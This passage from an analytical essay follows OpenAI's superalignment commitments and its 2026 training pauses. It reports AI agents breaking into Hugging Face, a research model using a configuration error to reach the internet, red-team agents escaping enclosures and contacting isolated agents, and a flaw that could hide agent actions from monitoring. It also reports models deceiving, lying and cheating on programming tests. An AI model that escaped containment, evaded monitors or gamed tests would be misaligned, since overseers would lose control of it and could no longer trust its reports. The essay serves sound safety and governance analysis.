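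Mowshowitz said he would welcome a commitment to halt, especially if OpenAI also called for other laboratories or regulators to adopt it, but he thought Miller had overstated its importance. He argued that a company that sets up a team to align superintelligence has already implied that it will not build a superintelligence unless it can claim that the team has succeeded. If it built one anyway, it would presumably have fooled itself into thinking the team had succeeded. A binding promise could make it easier for the company to fool itself, because it would lose its main business if it admitted that the problem was unsolved. He added that a company might also choose to fool others, although he preferred to give OpenAI the benefit of the doubt.

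This is a real weakness in Miller's proposal, but it comes from letting OpenAI judge whether the condition was met. The promise would be much safer if someone with no stake in the company's revenue decided. OpenAI said it had to convince the machine-learning and safety community, which would bring in outside judgment, but it didn't say who would speak for that community. Mowshowitz asked for something milder. He wanted a clear statement that if the project did not provably work, capabilities research would have to be constrained soon afterwards, and an explanation of how OpenAI planned to avoid being fooled.

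### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI never made Miller's promise, but it has made conditional ones, mainly in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement must have sufficient safeguards before the company deploys it. "Critical" capability, which could open up new routes to severe harm, requires safeguards during development too. These rules depend on what a model can do rather than on the date, and they do not require anyone to have solved alignment.

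OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, gives two reasons for the company's decision to slow down. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and early evidence suggested that Astra, a model the company had not yet released, might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity.

OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), its largest planned run of this kind remained on hold while the company gathered "more evidence of alignment". It also expanded its monitoring, which required roughly 20 percent as much computing as running the monitored models.

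EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports Sam Altman's view that the slowdown followed from OpenAI's commitment to intervene when capabilities begin to outpace its ability to ensure safety. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

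The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. According to a company statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the agents used unknown software flaws and misconfigured services to escape their enclosures, reach the live internet and communicate with agents they were meant to be isolated from. OpenAI fixed what they found, cut training off from the internet and resumed it on 1 October.

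The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

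These pauses count against the most cynical reading of 2023. A company that cared only about revenue would not lightly stop training its best models, and OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI with a competitor that was speeding up at the time. But the pauses were much smaller than what Miller had asked for. They lasted days or weeks, and OpenAI alone decided when each ended. Security failures and a capability threshold triggered them, rather than any finding that alignment was still unsolved.

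The most important difference is in the conditions for resuming. Mowshowitz had feared that a company under pressure to continue would convince itself that its models were aligned. OpenAI resumed in September on the basis of better containment, so it did not need to believe that. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI wrote that it relied heavily on security and sandboxing, which means running programs in closed environments that limit what they can reach, during research because "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm".

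This is honest, and it may be sensible for models near today's level, but it is a different project from superalignment. Containment works only while people, or AI systems they trust, can build barriers that the model cannot get through, and OpenAI's own agents had just found weaknesses in its barriers. The company now requires a model to pass a safety review, which the company runs itself, before moving from one stage to the next. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

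### Seven months before the deadline

At the start of December 2026, OpenAI had a little over seven months left to meet its goal and was not claiming to be close. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that when OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, it acknowledged that current models did not yet fully reflect the document. The company was looking for new training methods to help models absorb the principles. People can still mostly supervise these models, whereas the 2023 goal was about superintelligence.

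Leike, who moved to Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, remains an optimist. In January 2026 he published *Alignment is not solved*, subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable". He had worried that heavy use of reinforcement learning would produce agents that pursued their own goals and deceived people about it. Among early models trained this way, OpenAI's o1 was often deceptive in tests, its o3 lied a lot, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tests. He was still more hopeful than he had been in 2022. He told Transformer, for its article *No, alignment isn't solved*, that calling the problem solvable doesn't mean it has been solved, and that people have to keep doing the work.

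His former company has meanwhile moved towards its critics on one point. On 1 December, InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) described a proposal by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Developers could raise the limits as confidence in alignment and security grew, but would have to show adequate safeguards each time a model was about to cross one. Altman and Brockman argued that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if it far exceeded what they can understand. In 2023 OpenAI had treated aligning such systems as a technical problem for its researchers, but its leaders now said that society should decide how much smarter than people AI may become.

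This is the closest OpenAI has come to Miller's demand, and it would address the fear of losing to less careful rivals, since the limits would be part of shared standards. But its measure of capability is weak. OpenAI favours combining other tests with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 does about as well as if it gave each correct next word a one-in-ten chance, and lower scores are better. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, acknowledged that laboratories would find it hard to compare their scores, and that perplexity doesn't capture the improvement from letting a model reason step by step. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing a limit. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published scores, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.
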